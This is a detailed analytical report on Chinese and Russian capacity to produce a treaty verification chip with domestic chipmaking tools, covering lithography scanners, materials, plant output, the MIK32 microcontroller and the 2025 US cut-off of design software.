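Estimates of the domestic share of tools at Chinese plants in 2025 range from 21% to 35%, mainly because some count machines and others measure value. Chinese machines made up about 35% of the tools installed that year, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026). *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a Korean report using data from the Chinese analysis firm Jiwei, also gives 35% for installations, but only 23% by value. The research firm MIR, quoted in ifeng's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), puts the figure for wafer-processing tools at 21% by value, up from 10% in 2021.

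If Jiwei's two figures describe the same machines, the average Chinese tool cost about 55% as much as the average foreign one. This is probably partly because scanners, the most expensive machines in a plant, are mostly foreign.

The table lists each step of the production line. The shares for scanners, deposition and inspection come from China's semiconductor industry association, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The shares for etch and cleaning come from MIR. Most of the nodes are the toolmakers' own claims.

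| Step | Main Chinese makers | Finest node in reported production use | Share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | SMEE | 90 nm | 18% |
| Resist coating and developing | Kingsemi | 28 nm | No separate figure |
| Etch | AMEC, Naura | 5 nm | 37% |
| Deposition | Naura, Piotech | 14 nm | Over 40% |
| Ion implantation | Kingstone, CETC | 28 nm | Under 25% |
| Cleaning | ACM Research (Shanghai) | 28 nm | 30% |
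| Polishing | Hwatsing | 28 nm | Perhaps 30% |
| Inspection and measurement | Skyverse | 28 nm | About 25% |

The polishing figure is a rough estimate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese companies, almost entirely Hwatsing, had nearly 11% of the world market for polishing tools in 2023. China buys about 37% of the world's chipmaking equipment, so if Hwatsing sold almost all its tools in China, its share of the Chinese market would have been about 30%.

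The evidence that domestic tools work is strongest for etching. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) repeats reports that 5-nanometre lines use AMEC's etchers. By June 2026, AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). A company could exaggerate how advanced a node its tools are used for, but chipmakers would be unlikely to keep buying chambers that did not work.

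A tool used at 28 nanometres may still do only some of a plant's etching or deposition. CSET reports that by 2024 Chinese companies had 35% of the world market for machines that strip off used photoresist, but 11% for dry etch and less than 1% for atomic layer deposition. The small share in atomic layer deposition matters for 28-nanometre transistors with metal gates, because plants use it to make the insulator under those gates. But foundries have also sold 28-nanometre processes with the older silicon gates, and a security chip could use one of those.

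Chinese toolmakers are still growing quickly. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) finds that they gained world market share in 2025 in tools for ion implantation, deposition, etch and cleaning. Nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by 13.9% to 49.1% in the first half of 2026, though *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that margins mostly did not rise. Orders extend into 2027, but slow deliveries of components could delay the machines, according to *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026). If some of those components are foreign, a complete cut-off would hurt the toolmakers as well as the plants.

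### SMEE's dry scanners

State-owned Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) is China's established scanner maker. Its most advanced shipping product is a dry 193-nanometre scanner with a resolution of 90 nanometres. TrendForce reports that SMEE said in May 2025 that this machine was in mass production. That statement is about making the scanner, and is not evidence that any plant uses it to make 90-nanometre chips in volume. The association's 18% for lithography consists mostly of tools for older chips and for packaging.

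In December 2025, China's science ministry awarded SMEE a contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for a 248-nanometre scanner. Tom's Hardware reports a specified resolution of 110 nanometres and an overlay of 15 nanometres, and considers this a useful sign of what SMEE can reliably build. The specification is better evidence than a trade-show announcement because it records what a government buyer expected to receive.

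In 2024, China's industry ministry listed a better dry lithography machine, with a resolution of 65 nanometres and an overlay of 8 nanometres. Tom's Hardware reported then that the machine was not yet commercially available and that the ministry had not named its maker. It is unclear whether any plant has used one in production since.

### The immersion scanners on trial

China has announced an immersion scanner before, in June 2020, when SMEE promised a 28-nanometre machine for 2021 or 2022. TrendForce writes that the news soon faded. State media later reported that SMEE had succeeded, then deleted the claim. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* advises caution about such announcements because local governments and companies win recognition and funding from Beijing by reporting progress.

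The evidence for a domestic immersion scanner is better this time. Since September 2025, SMIC has been testing one from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. In July 2026, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), named the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023 that has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

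Other reports give different numbers. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says that Aishengna had delivered its first five by the end of July, while Reuters still expected deliveries later in the year. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 by the end of the year. The two companies share an address, so these counts probably overlap. Even 12 is few compared with the 95 deep-ultraviolet scanners that China imported in 2025, a figure cited in TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026).

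SMEE may have its own 28-nanometre scanner. TrendForce cites a post on a Chinese finance site saying that the scanner was in the last stage of customer validation in March 2026. Tom's Hardware wrote in the summer that no plant had ever deployed it.

The Financial Times compared the scanner at SMIC to ASML's NXT:1950i, which dates from 2008. A design of that age would be old for a 7-nanometre line but about right for an early 28-nanometre one. However, the comparison covers only the design, and neither Aishengna nor Yuliangsheng has published figures for overlay or speed.

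### From a delivered machine to a qualified one

When a plant receives a new scanner, its engineers first check that it prints the right line widths across the whole wafer and lines up with layers printed on the plant's other scanners. They then run full batches of real chips and compare the yield with batches made on a trusted machine. Finally, they spend months tracking how often it breaks down and how far it drifts before they trust it with customers' orders. SMIC is partway through this process. It is using the domestic scanner on simpler chips while engineers refine it, and still relies on ASML's machines for production.

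ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026) reports that Korean experts expect testing to take two to three years, with initial yields of 10–20%. Profitable mass production needs yields of about 90%. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) is more pessimistic and compares the Chinese scanner with ASML's first EUV prototypes, which reached customers in 2007–2008, about ten years before TSMC used the technology in volume. But EUV was an entirely new technology. ASML's own immersion scanners are a better precedent, and they took only about three years to go from the first prototype to volume machines in 2006. SMIC reportedly aims to start using the Chinese scanner in production in 2027, but a qualified machine in 2028 or 2029 seems more likely.

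In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a much later forecast, expecting Chinese immersion scanners at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the July news as an embarrassment for that forecast, but five machines are not commercial scale, so the group could still be right. JP Morgan's analysts dismissed the new machines because high-volume manufacturing depends on reliability "over thousands of wafer runs". A treaty chip does not need production at that scale, since a million small verification chips would take a few hundred wafers.

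### Foreign parts inside the Chinese scanners

The lens is the hardest part to replace. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's. Zeiss told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and the newspaper's sources suggested Yuliangsheng could have obtained them second-hand. If the lenses come out of old ASML scanners, each new Chinese machine uses up a foreign one, and the number of scanners in China hardly grows. Huawei's investment arm has funded Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, an optics company spun off from a maker of laser crystals, to develop a domestic lens.

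The laser is a smaller problem. Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton dominate the market, but Beijing RSLaser has supplied light sources for SMEE's older scanners and reportedly for its immersion machine. U-Precision, which grew out of Tsinghua University, makes the stages that carry the wafer. Reports on the new scanners cite lenses and lasers as bottlenecks more than stages. They also mention unspecified critical components from Japan and say that delays at local suppliers slowed production in 2026.

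SMEE's statements are hard to reconcile. In March 2026 the company showed technology that City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026) described as 100% in-house. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that by November SMEE was claiming that over 90% of the key components in its front-end scanners were domestic. The second figure is more believable, but 90% is not enough if the missing part is the lens, because a scanner cannot work without one.

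A cut-off would affect future machines more than those already delivered. A delivered scanner with a Zeiss lens should be able to use it for years. Its laser will need new chambers sooner, but RSLaser might be able to supply a replacement. Aishengna's 20 machines for 2027 are much less certain.

### Photoresist, mask blanks and gases

Even a fab with all the machines it needs can't run without photoresist. Each wavelength needs its own kind, and four Japanese companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm, lead the market. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the resist used in immersion scanners, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). They are further along with 248-nanometre resist, which Red Avenue's subsidiary Kempur sells to Chinese fabs. Nata, another Chinese company, makes some 193-nanometre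 resist.

Production would need only small amounts of photoresist. If coating a wafer once takes 3 millilitres, the 6,800 passes for a million small chips use about 20 litres, and the 80,000 passes for large chips use 240 litres. If a quarter of the layers need immersion, 5 to 60 litres of that would be immersion resist, which a pilot plant could make. Making it pure and consistent from batch to batch would be harder, and engineers would also have to adjust exposure and etching to suit the new resist. Since imported resist does not keep long, the state would need to start this work before imports were cut off.

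Mask blanks, the coated glass plates on which mask shops write the patterns, also come mainly from Japan, where Hoya and Shin-Etsu are leading suppliers. But blanks are easy to stockpile. A chip with 40 layers needs about 40 masks, and each mask can print many thousands of wafers, so 120 blanks would be enough for the first design and two complete revisions. Blanks without resist keep for years, and a mask shop can add the resist later.

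The mask shop also needs a machine to write the masks. China has some imported machines, and in 2025 Hangzhou's city government announced a domestic electron-beam writer, Xizhi, with a claimed line width of 8 nanometres. CSIS thinks such machines suit masks and prototypes but are far too slow to make chips in volume.

Specialty gases look like the least serious of these dependencies. Linde, Air Liquide and Japanese companies are large suppliers of etching and deposition gases, but China has its own producers, including Peric and Huate. ASML has approved some of Huate's gas mixtures for the lasers in its scanners. China does import most of its helium, which cools wafers during etching, but two major sources are Qatar and Russia, which don't take part in the chip controls.

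### The targets and the 50% rule

China set itself targets for domestic tools in 2015. The table uses the list in CSIS's study of allied controls.

| Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tools for 90–32 nm | 2020 | Missed: 10–15% of all tools bought in China in 2023 |
| Half of 90 nm scanners | 2020 | Almost certainly missed: SMEE claimed mass production only in 2025 |
| Domestic immersion scanners | 2025 | Missed: SMIC began testing one in September 2025 |

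None of these targets mentions 28 nanometres, but a 28-nanometre production line cannot use only Chinese equipment until China meets the third target. China also aimed for 30% domestic equipment in 2025. It met this target by number of machines (35%) but not by value (21–23%).

China now requires companies seeking approval for a new or expanded chip plant to show in their procurement tenders that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese, according to a Reuters report carried by GDN Online in December 2025. The government has not published the rule. Tom's Hardware's *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools* adds that the authorities grant waivers to advanced plants and that China cannot make enough scanners to meet demand. Some companies aim higher, including the memory maker YMTC, which wants 70%, according to Li (2026) in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking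 tools*.

The 50% domestic-tool requirement mostly affects mature plants, because advanced ones can get waivers. This helps a state that wants a treaty chip, since engineers on new 28- and 65-nanometre lines will get used to Chinese tools and find their faults. But a plant can meet the requirement without having any Chinese lithography scanners.

### Did controls slow China or create its tool industry?

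Chinese industry insiders told Yicai Global that foreign restrictions had sped up the growth of domestic toolmakers (*China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*). CSET also thinks the controls almost certainly raised demand for Chinese tools. CSIS objects that China came to dominate solar cell manufacturing equipment even though the United States placed no controls on that equipment. It also cites an analysis by the research firm Bernstein, in which a product's complexity predicted China's progress better than controls did.

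Many mature plants turned away from foreign tools even though they could still buy most of them, which is evidence against the view that Chinese chipmakers use domestic suppliers only when they have no choice. In the year to March 2026, five large Japanese toolmakers' sales to China fell by 12%, the first fall on record, and sales by the three that make wafer-processing tools fell by 20%. ifeng points out that China's total spending on equipment hardly changed in 2025, at $49.3 billion. Some buyers may have been working through stockpiles of Japanese tools, but the rising share of domestic tools in MIR's data suggests that many had switched. Japanese licensing rules explain little of this, since few of them affect tools for mature plants. Lower prices, government pressure and fear of future controls are more likely reasons.

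A mature plant with no listed owner could import most models of etcher and dry scanner without a licence. From 2021 to 2025, Chinese toolmakers' share of etch purchases rose from 10% to 37%, while lithography remained one of China's weakest segments. The controls were similar for both tools, so they can't explain the difference. It arose because scanners are much harder to make, which is consistent with Bernstein's analysis.

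The case that controls slowed China is strongest for the components of its chipmaking tools. A Chinese scanner maker that could buy lenses from Zeiss and lasers from Cymer would surely be further along. Fear of controls probably brought Chinese toolmakers customers at mature nodes, while limits on foreign parts and expertise held back the scanner, their most difficult machine. Better evidence would come from comparing mature plants whose owners are on the Entity List with similar plants whose owners are not, before and after each listing. If the listed owners' plants switched to Chinese tools much faster, that would show an effect of the controls themselves. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

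### Making the example chip with Chinese tools only

No chipmaker is known to run a complete production line using only Chinese tools, so the following assessment is inferred from the tools' specifications. It assumes the plant can also get Chinese photoresist of adequate quality.

SMEE's 248-nanometre scanner is good enough for the 130-nanometre node, judging by its specifications. Its resolution of 110 nanometres allows a pitch of 220 nanometres, and the tightest pitch on this version of the chip is 310. If misalignment can be up to a fifth of the line width, a 130-nanometre gate tolerates 26 nanometres, and the scanner's misalignment is 15. The large chip, which is the relevant one at this node, needs 80,000 wafer passes through the scanner at 80% yield. Even at 30 wafers an hour, about a tenth of the speed of a modern ASML machine, one scanner would finish in under four months.

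Getting the line to work would take longer than printing the chips. Plants normally introduce a new tool among machines they already know, so they can tell which one caused a defect. On an all-Chinese line, any of the machines could be the cause, so trial runs could well take a year or more.

The 65-nanometre version has metal lines 90 nanometres wide, exactly the resolution of SMEE's best scanner in series production, so the plant would have no margin for errors in focus or exposure. But each state draws its own layout, so it could space the lines 220 nanometres apart instead of 180 and accept a chip about a fifth larger. The dry machine that the ministry listed in 2024 would solve the problem without a layout change, if a plant can get one.

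That machine's overlay error of 8 nanometres would use up nearly all of the roughly 9 nanometres that the metal layer of the 28-nanometre version tolerates, so printing that layer in two dry passes would probably fail.

So the 28-nanometre version needs one of the new immersion scanners. The table gives the estimated time for one scanner to print a million working chips, assuming that 10 of the 40 layers need immersion and that the scanner prints 30 wafers an hour without stopping. The first and last rows use the lowest yield the Korean experts expect, 10%. The experts did not give a chip size, which affects the yield. If their figure is for a 100-square-millimetre chip, and defects fall at random, then about 79% of 10-square-millimetre chips would work, which is the yield used in the middle row.

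| Chip size | Yield | Wafers | Immersion passes | Time on one scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm² | 10% | 1,560 | 15,600 | 22 days |
| 10 mm² | 79% | 200 | 2,000 | 3 days |
| 100 mm² | 10% | 15,900 | 159,000 | 7 months |

Chinese dry scanners may not align accurately enough for some of the other 30 layers. If the immersion scanner had to print all 40 layers, these times would quadruple, and the large chip would take well over two years on one machine or about six months on five.

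A commercial chipmaker would reject a scanner with these yields, but a state that wanted a verification chip badly enough could use it before it was qualified. The scanner would still have to align well enough for the chips to work, and only SMIC and its suppliers can currently tell whether it does.

A total cut-off would also leave China with the foreign scanners it already has. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) estimates that China owns several hundred deep-ultraviolet machines, which need specialised maintenance about every six months. A plant would use these first and bring in Chinese scanners as the foreign ones failed.

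## Russia's chipmaking under a full equipment embargo

Unlike China, which can still buy most of the tools for a mature plant, Russia can't legally buy any of them from the United States, Europe or Japan, not even old machines or those for coarse nodes. It could probably still make the 130-nanometre version of the example chip on imported machines it already has. It could make the 65-nanometre version only in prototype quantities, and it has no plant that could make the 28-nanometre one.

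### What the embargo covers

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States started to require a licence for all electronics on its control list and adopted a policy of refusing nearly every application. The requirement covered the catch-all entries for ordinary fab tools, which most Chinese plants working at mature nodes can buy without a licence. A new foreign direct product rule extended it to many goods made abroad with US technology, but exempted countries that adopted similar bans. The European Union adopted its ban a day later and included technical assistance, so European engineers may not repair the machines. Japan followed in March and Taiwan in April.

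| Purchase | Unlisted mature plant in China | Any plant in Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US etch or deposition tool | No licence needed | Licence needed, almost always refused |
| New dry scanner from ASML | No licence needed | Banned |
| Repairs and parts for that scanner | Allowed | Banned |
| Mature chips from a Taiwanese foundry | Generally allowed | Banned above very low limits |

Taiwan's limits on chip exports to Russia include a maximum clock speed of 25 megahertz, which even a simple modern microcontroller exceeds, so Russia can't turn to Taiwan for a verification chip. Russian processor designers had relied heavily on Taiwan's TSMC, which made Baikal Electronics' processors and MCST's newer Elbrus models, mostly at 28 nanometres, until it stopped supplying Russia in 2022. The best Russian process in series production is 90 nanometres, which needs roughly four to ten times as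 much silicon as 28 nanometres for the same logic.

Some foreign chips still reach Russia. heise's *Chip production* mentions that researchers found Texas Instruments signal processors, made at 40 nanometres and finer, in misfired Russian cruise missiles. Russia can use diverted chips to guide missiles, but they cannot replace a verification chip that the state makes itself.

### The plants at Zelenograd

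Russia's main plants for digital chips are in Zelenograd, a district of Moscow. The best account of the leading plant, Mikron, predates the embargo. In *Путешествие к центру микроэлектроники*, Kovalevsky (2018) interviewed a Mikron process engineer, who said the plant produced about 1,000 wafers a month, all 200 millimetres across. Mikron hoped to reach 1,500 soon and 3,000 later. It made chips in volume at 180 and 90 nanometres, and each wafer took three to four months. It had made only prototypes at 65 nanometres, so TrendForce's range of 65 to 250 nanometres for the plant is too wide if it refers to volume production.

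There seems to be no public figure for Mikron's output or yield since the embargo. The closest is in a Technopolis Moscow press release, *Moscow SEZ Resident Starts Production of Russian Microcontroller* (2021), which puts Mikron's output at more than 4 billion items a year. At 1,000 wafers a month, that would leave less than 0.1 square millimetres of silicon per item. Either wafer output had grown several times over or the 4 billion figure is wrong.

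The second plant belongs to NM-Tech, which took over the bankrupt company Angstrem-T. Angstrem-T had bought some of the plant's tools second-hand from the American chipmaker AMD. CNews, a Russian technology site, reports that NM-Tech has mastered 250- and 130-nanometre processes and is developing a 90-nanometre one. The company plans to reach full capacity in 2028, and a draft government programme puts that capacity at 15,000 wafers a month. A state bank has lent it up to 116.4 billion roubles, repayable by the end of 2027, before the plant is due to reach full capacity.

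The embargo doesn't explain all of this slowness. According to ZeptoBars' *Mikron 1663RU1* (2015), Mikron licensed its 90-nanometre process from STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, in 2010. Tiny volumes and a lack of money then delayed the transfer, while Mikron could still buy what it wanted. Mikron is still short of money. CNews' *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование* (2026) reports that it made a loss in 2025 and has pledged buildings and equipment against loans of more than 11.6 billion roubles, mostly to refinance older debt. Russia was already about 15 years behind in 2018. The embargo has probably made catching up much harder, but it has not shut the existing lines.

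### Keeping old machines running

In August 2026 NM-Tech pledged hundreds of items as loan collateral for a second time, and the loan document is unusually good evidence of what the company owns. According to CNews, the items include two ASML PAS 5500 lithography machines, one using 248-nanometre light and the other 365-nanometre light, as well as etch and metal-deposition tools from Applied Materials and resist-coating machines from Tokyo Electron. The 130-nanometre version needs a lithography machine of the 248-nanometre type.

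The PAS 5500 machines in Russian plants can't all have been smuggled, although Tom's Hardware's *Russia completes development of 30-year-old outdated lithography tool* describes them that way. Mikron's engineer said in 2018 that the plant had bought all its equipment new from the manufacturers, and Angstrem-T also bought its equipment before the embargo. Smuggling seems likelier for extra machines and spare parts. The PAS 5500 was once very common, so many used ones exist around the world, and a plant can strip one machine to repair another.

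It is hard to judge from outside how long this can go on. Experts told CNews that NM-Tech's success would depend on servicing its imported tools and getting consistent results from batch to batch. Mikron's engineer said that the plant increasingly used Russian process gases and chemicals. More recently, First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said that Russia had learned to make about 60 critical materials in three years, but he didn't say how many a complete line needs (Dexter, 2026, *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф для производства 130-нанометровых чипов*).

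### The domestic scanner, promised and delivered

The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center (ZNTC) is developing Russia's own lithography machines with the Belarusian company Planar. The table compares the official targets with progress. TrendForce is the source for the targets for the 130-nanometre machine and for finer chips.

| Goal | Promised for | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| 350 nm machine | First delivery in December 2026 | On sale since spring 2026 |
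| 130 nm machine | 2026 | Prototype built, acceptance tests due to finish by the end of the year |
| 90 nm scanner | No date | Specification written, contractor not yet chosen in September |
| 65 nm chips | 2026 | Prototypes only, at Mikron in 2018 |
| 28 nm chips | 2027 | Plant still being planned or built |
| 14 nm chips | 2030 | Plant to be finished by 2036 |

ZNTC announced the 350-nanometre lithography machine in March 2025 (www1.ru's *First 350 Nanometer Photolithographer in Russia Developed in Zelenograd* (2025)). It prints up to 43 wafers an hour, each 200 millimetres in diameter. Dexter reports that each machine takes about 18 months to build once the customer has paid half the price. The first goes to a Moscow plant that makes micromechanical parts, not processors.

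The 130-nanometre machine matters more for the example chip. In РИА Новости's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026), industry minister Anton Alikhanov said that Russia had tested its own laser for the machine. He said the only other countries that make such lasers are the United States and Japan, but RSLaser in Beijing makes them too.

ZNTC plans to start producing its 130-nanometre machine in 2027, according to www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026). Heise expects it to be usable in 2027 or 2028, while Shilov (2026), in *Russian firm completes country's first 130nm-capable chipmaking tool*, thinks volume production is unlikely before 2029. The later dates are more convincing because the 350-nanometre machine was due for first delivery 21 months after its announcement. The 130-nanometre prototype was announced in August 2026,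 so at the same pace the first machine would reach a customer around May 2028, and the plant would then have to qualify it.

Masks look easier to make. CNews reports that Russia has built an electron-beam mask writer with a resolution of 150 nanometres. Mask patterns are four times larger than the patterns they print, so a 130-nanometre line on the chip is 520 nanometres wide on the mask, well within the machine's resolution.

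An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences wants to reach finer nodes by skipping immersion scanners and going straight to extreme-ultraviolet light. Lee and Kuo's *Russia unveils 10-year roadmap for EUV lithography development* describes a plan that starts in 2026 and uses light of 11.2 nanometres. The first machine, due by 2028, would print 40-nanometre chips at a little over five wafers an hour, in fields of at most 3 by 3 millimetres, according to *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037*. That field is too small for the example chip, which would cover about 20 square millimetres at 40 nanometres. A 28-nanometre machine would follow between 2029 and 2032. The simpler targets have slipped, so a treaty negotiator should probably ignore these dates.

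### The MIK32 Amur

Mikron's MIK32 Amur is the nearest Russian equivalent of the example chip. It is a microcontroller (a small processor with its own memory and peripherals) with built-in encryption, developed by the Moscow institute NIIMA Progress. CNX Software's *Mikron MIK32* reports that the chip's processor core, SCR1, comes from Syntacore in St Petersburg. The core uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone can implement without a licence. Syntacore's *SCR1 Microcontroller Core* lists the source code as part of the product, so a state could read the core line by line, as it could with OpenTitan.

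Mikron's *Микроконтроллер MIK32 Амур (К1948ВК015/018)* (2026), the chip's data sheet, makes it possible to check the design against what a minimal verification chip needs.

| Need | What the MIK32 offers |
|---|---|
| Processor | 32-bit, up to 32 MHz |
| Memory | 16 KB of RAM, 8 KB of rewritable storage, external flash |
| Timekeeping | Real-time clock, with a battery supply |
| Encryption | Hardware for AES and the Russian ciphers Kuznyechik and Magma |
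| Signatures others can check | No dedicated hardware listed |
| Random numbers | No source listed |
| Permanent key storage | 256 bits that can be written once |
| Tamper detection | Voltage and clock monitors, temperature sensor |

The ciphers in the table use the same secret key to create a code and to check it, so an inspector who could check the chip's messages could also forge them. A treaty chip needs signatures that use separate private and public keys, and the MIK32 would have to compute these signatures in software. If each signature takes 10 million processor cycles, the chip could produce one in about a third of a second at 32 megahertz, fast enough to sign regular power readings. The MIK32's lack of a random-number source is a more serious problem, because predictable random numbers can reveal the private key. Mikron would have to add a source to the chip, or the board would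 need a second chip that both sides trusted.

The data sheet doesn't give the node, but 180 nanometres is the most likely. Most of Mikron's output in 2018 was at that node, and SPbSTU's *RISC-V для учёбы* describes Hackee, another microcontroller with the same core, which Mikron makes at 180 nanometres. Hackee runs at 85 megahertz and has 128 kilobytes of RAM, the same amount as OpenTitan's Earl Grey. So a Russian plant can already make a chip with a processor and memory comparable to OpenTitan's, though without most of its security hardware.

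In 2021 Mikron's general manager, Gulnara Khasianova, called the MIK32 the first fully domestic RISC-V microcontroller because its whole design cycle took place in Russia. That description fits the design work but not the manufacturing, since almost all of Mikron's tools are foreign. If Mikron licensed its 180-nanometre process, as it did its 90-nanometre one, the chip's basic logic cells and memories probably derive from foreign designs too. Mikron hasn't said which design software its engineers used, but in 2021 they could still license American programs, as most of the world's chip designers did.

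The first trial wafers of the MIK32 were in testing in November 2021, and Technopolis Moscow promised deliveries from October 2022, but general sales began only around February 2024. The embargo began after the trial wafers and before general sales. It may have caused some of the delay, but Russian chip projects were often late before it. Mikron also sells versions of the MIK32 without the analogue input, the analogue output or the write-once memory. It gives no reason, but chipmakers often sell partly defective chips this way, so these versions may be a sign of imperfect yield. A version without the write-once memory would be a poor choice for a treaty chip because it has nowhere permanent to keep a key.

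### Which version Russia could make

No Russian plant is known to have made a treaty chip or an OpenTitan chip, so these estimates are inferred from the figures above. They assume 200-millimetre wafers and Mikron's 2018 output of 1,000 wafers a month. For the MIK32, they assume a chip area of 64 square millimetres, which is the area of its package and therefore the largest the chip could be. Russian yields are unknown, so the table shows a good yield and a bad one.

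| Chip | Yield | Wafers for a million | Months of Mikron's 2018 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIK32, at most 64 mm² | 80% | 3,000 | 3 |
| MIK32, at most 64 mm² | 20% | 11,900 | 12 |
| Large 130 nm version, 100 mm² | 80% | 4,700 | 5 |
| Large 130 nm version, 100 mm² | 20% | 18,900 | 19 |

A plant wouldn't stop making chips for bank cards and passports to supply a treaty, but with a tenth of its output Russia could make between 64,000 and 250,000 of the large 130-nanometre chips a year. That is too few to put one beside every AI accelerator in the world, but it might well be enough for those in Russia. If NM-Tech reached its planned 15,000 wafers a month, it could make a million chips in about five weeks at full output, even at the low yield.

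All this depends on foreign tools that are already installed. Making the chip with only domestic tools is much further off. If the Russian 130-nanometre machine works as fast as the 350-nanometre one, it could print a million large chips at 80% yield by running non-stop for about six months. But a production line also needs etchers, deposition tools and other equipment, and in 2018 Mikron's engineer saw almost no finished Russian machines of any kind.

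Falling back on the 350-nanometre machine would not solve even the printing problem, because at that node the large chip would grow to about 725 square millimetres and the machine's exposure field is only 484. A chip as simple as the MIK32 would fit, at up to about 240 square millimetres. A state with only this machine would therefore have to simplify the design as well as use a coarser node.

Mikron could make the 65-nanometre version in small numbers if its prototype process still works. One container of 25 wafers holds about 19,000 chips of 36 square millimetres, so even a 20% yield would give nearly 4,000 working chips, enough for a trial or a few sensitive sites. Anything finer requires a new plant or a partner. Mikron's parent company, Element, plans a 55–40-nanometre plant in Tatarstan with "technology donors" in China, according to CNews' *«Элемент» строит современный завод по производству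 чипов 55-40 нм* (2026). CNews has also seen a strategy for a separate 14-nanometre plant, but preparation alone would last until 2029.

A Chinese foundry could make the 28-nanometre version for Russia much sooner, but it would take a legal risk, because US rules on Russia also cover many chips that foreign plants make with American tools. A foundry that still buys those tools might refuse the order unless the US government approved it. Russia would also have to trust China, though perhaps not completely if every device already paired a Chinese chip with an American one.

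If Russia insisted on its own chip, 130 nanometres would be the sensible choice. Its partners could still use 28 nanometres if the treaty specified the chip's behaviour and not its node. The specification would then have to set a response deadline that the slowest chip could meet. Otherwise, the device would treat a slow Russian chip as faulty and lock down.

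## The 2025 cut-off of chip-design software to China

A state with a complete production line still needs software to design the chip. Three companies dominate the market for this software: the American firms Synopsys and Cadence, and Germany's Siemens, which runs its design-software business from the United States. For five to six weeks in 2025, the US government restricted their sales of it to China.

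Another cut-off would delay a Chinese team designing a verification chip at a mature node, but it probably wouldn't stop the project. Installed programs would keep running for months or years, and a German group has already made a simple security chip at 130 nanometres mostly with open-source tools. The factory's design files and a few closed IP blocks are harder to replace than the software, though a Chinese factory could supply most of them itself.

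### The letters and their withdrawal

The Bureau of Industry and Security notified Siemens first, on 23 May 2025, of new controls on electronic design automation (EDA) software for customers in China and for Chinese military users anywhere, according to the company's software chief (Hemmelgarn, 2025, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*). Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts (Synopsys, 2025).

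Cadence described its letter in a public filing. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), the letter required a licence for all software and technology under two control-list entries, 3D991 and 3E991, if any party to the sale was in China. These entries are catch-alls for ordinary electronics, and exports to China under them normally need no licence. The letters therefore applied to software for 130-nanometre chips as well as 3-nanometre ones.

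Lawyers call this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. It binds only the company that receives it, and the bureau had traditionally used such letters to restrict sales to particular buyers. In Kirkland & Ellis's view, naming China itself as the risk is new.

Synopsys interpreted its letter broadly. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the company blocked sales and deliveries in China and stopped taking new orders there. It also closed its customer support portal to Chinese customers, and the restrictions covered global customers' employees in China, according to Tech Monitor. Software already installed on customers' own computers could keep running, but Kirkland & Ellis writes that updates, patches and other services had to stop. By mid-June Synopsys had resumed selling some IP blocks and hardware but not its main design tools, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited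 Sales in China* (2025).

Installed copies eventually stop working, because customers usually rent design software for a fixed term and the vendor's key expires when the term ends. If terms last three years and end on evenly spread dates, about 3% of Synopsys's Chinese licences would have expired during the 34 days of its restrictions, and half would have expired if the restrictions had lasted 18 months. Vendors could not simply have sent new keys, because US software controls also cover keys that renew an existing licence, as Thompson Hine points out.

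The official reason for the letters was the risk of military use. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) instead attributes them to Beijing's slow approval of rare earth exports, which Washington thought violated the spirit of a trade agreement reached in Geneva. The ban remained in place immediately after talks in London in June. On 2 July the bureau withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect, and Synopsys (2025) began restoring access. Siemens also resumed sales and support, according to China Daily. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) describes the withdrawal as part of a deal in which both countries eased restrictions.

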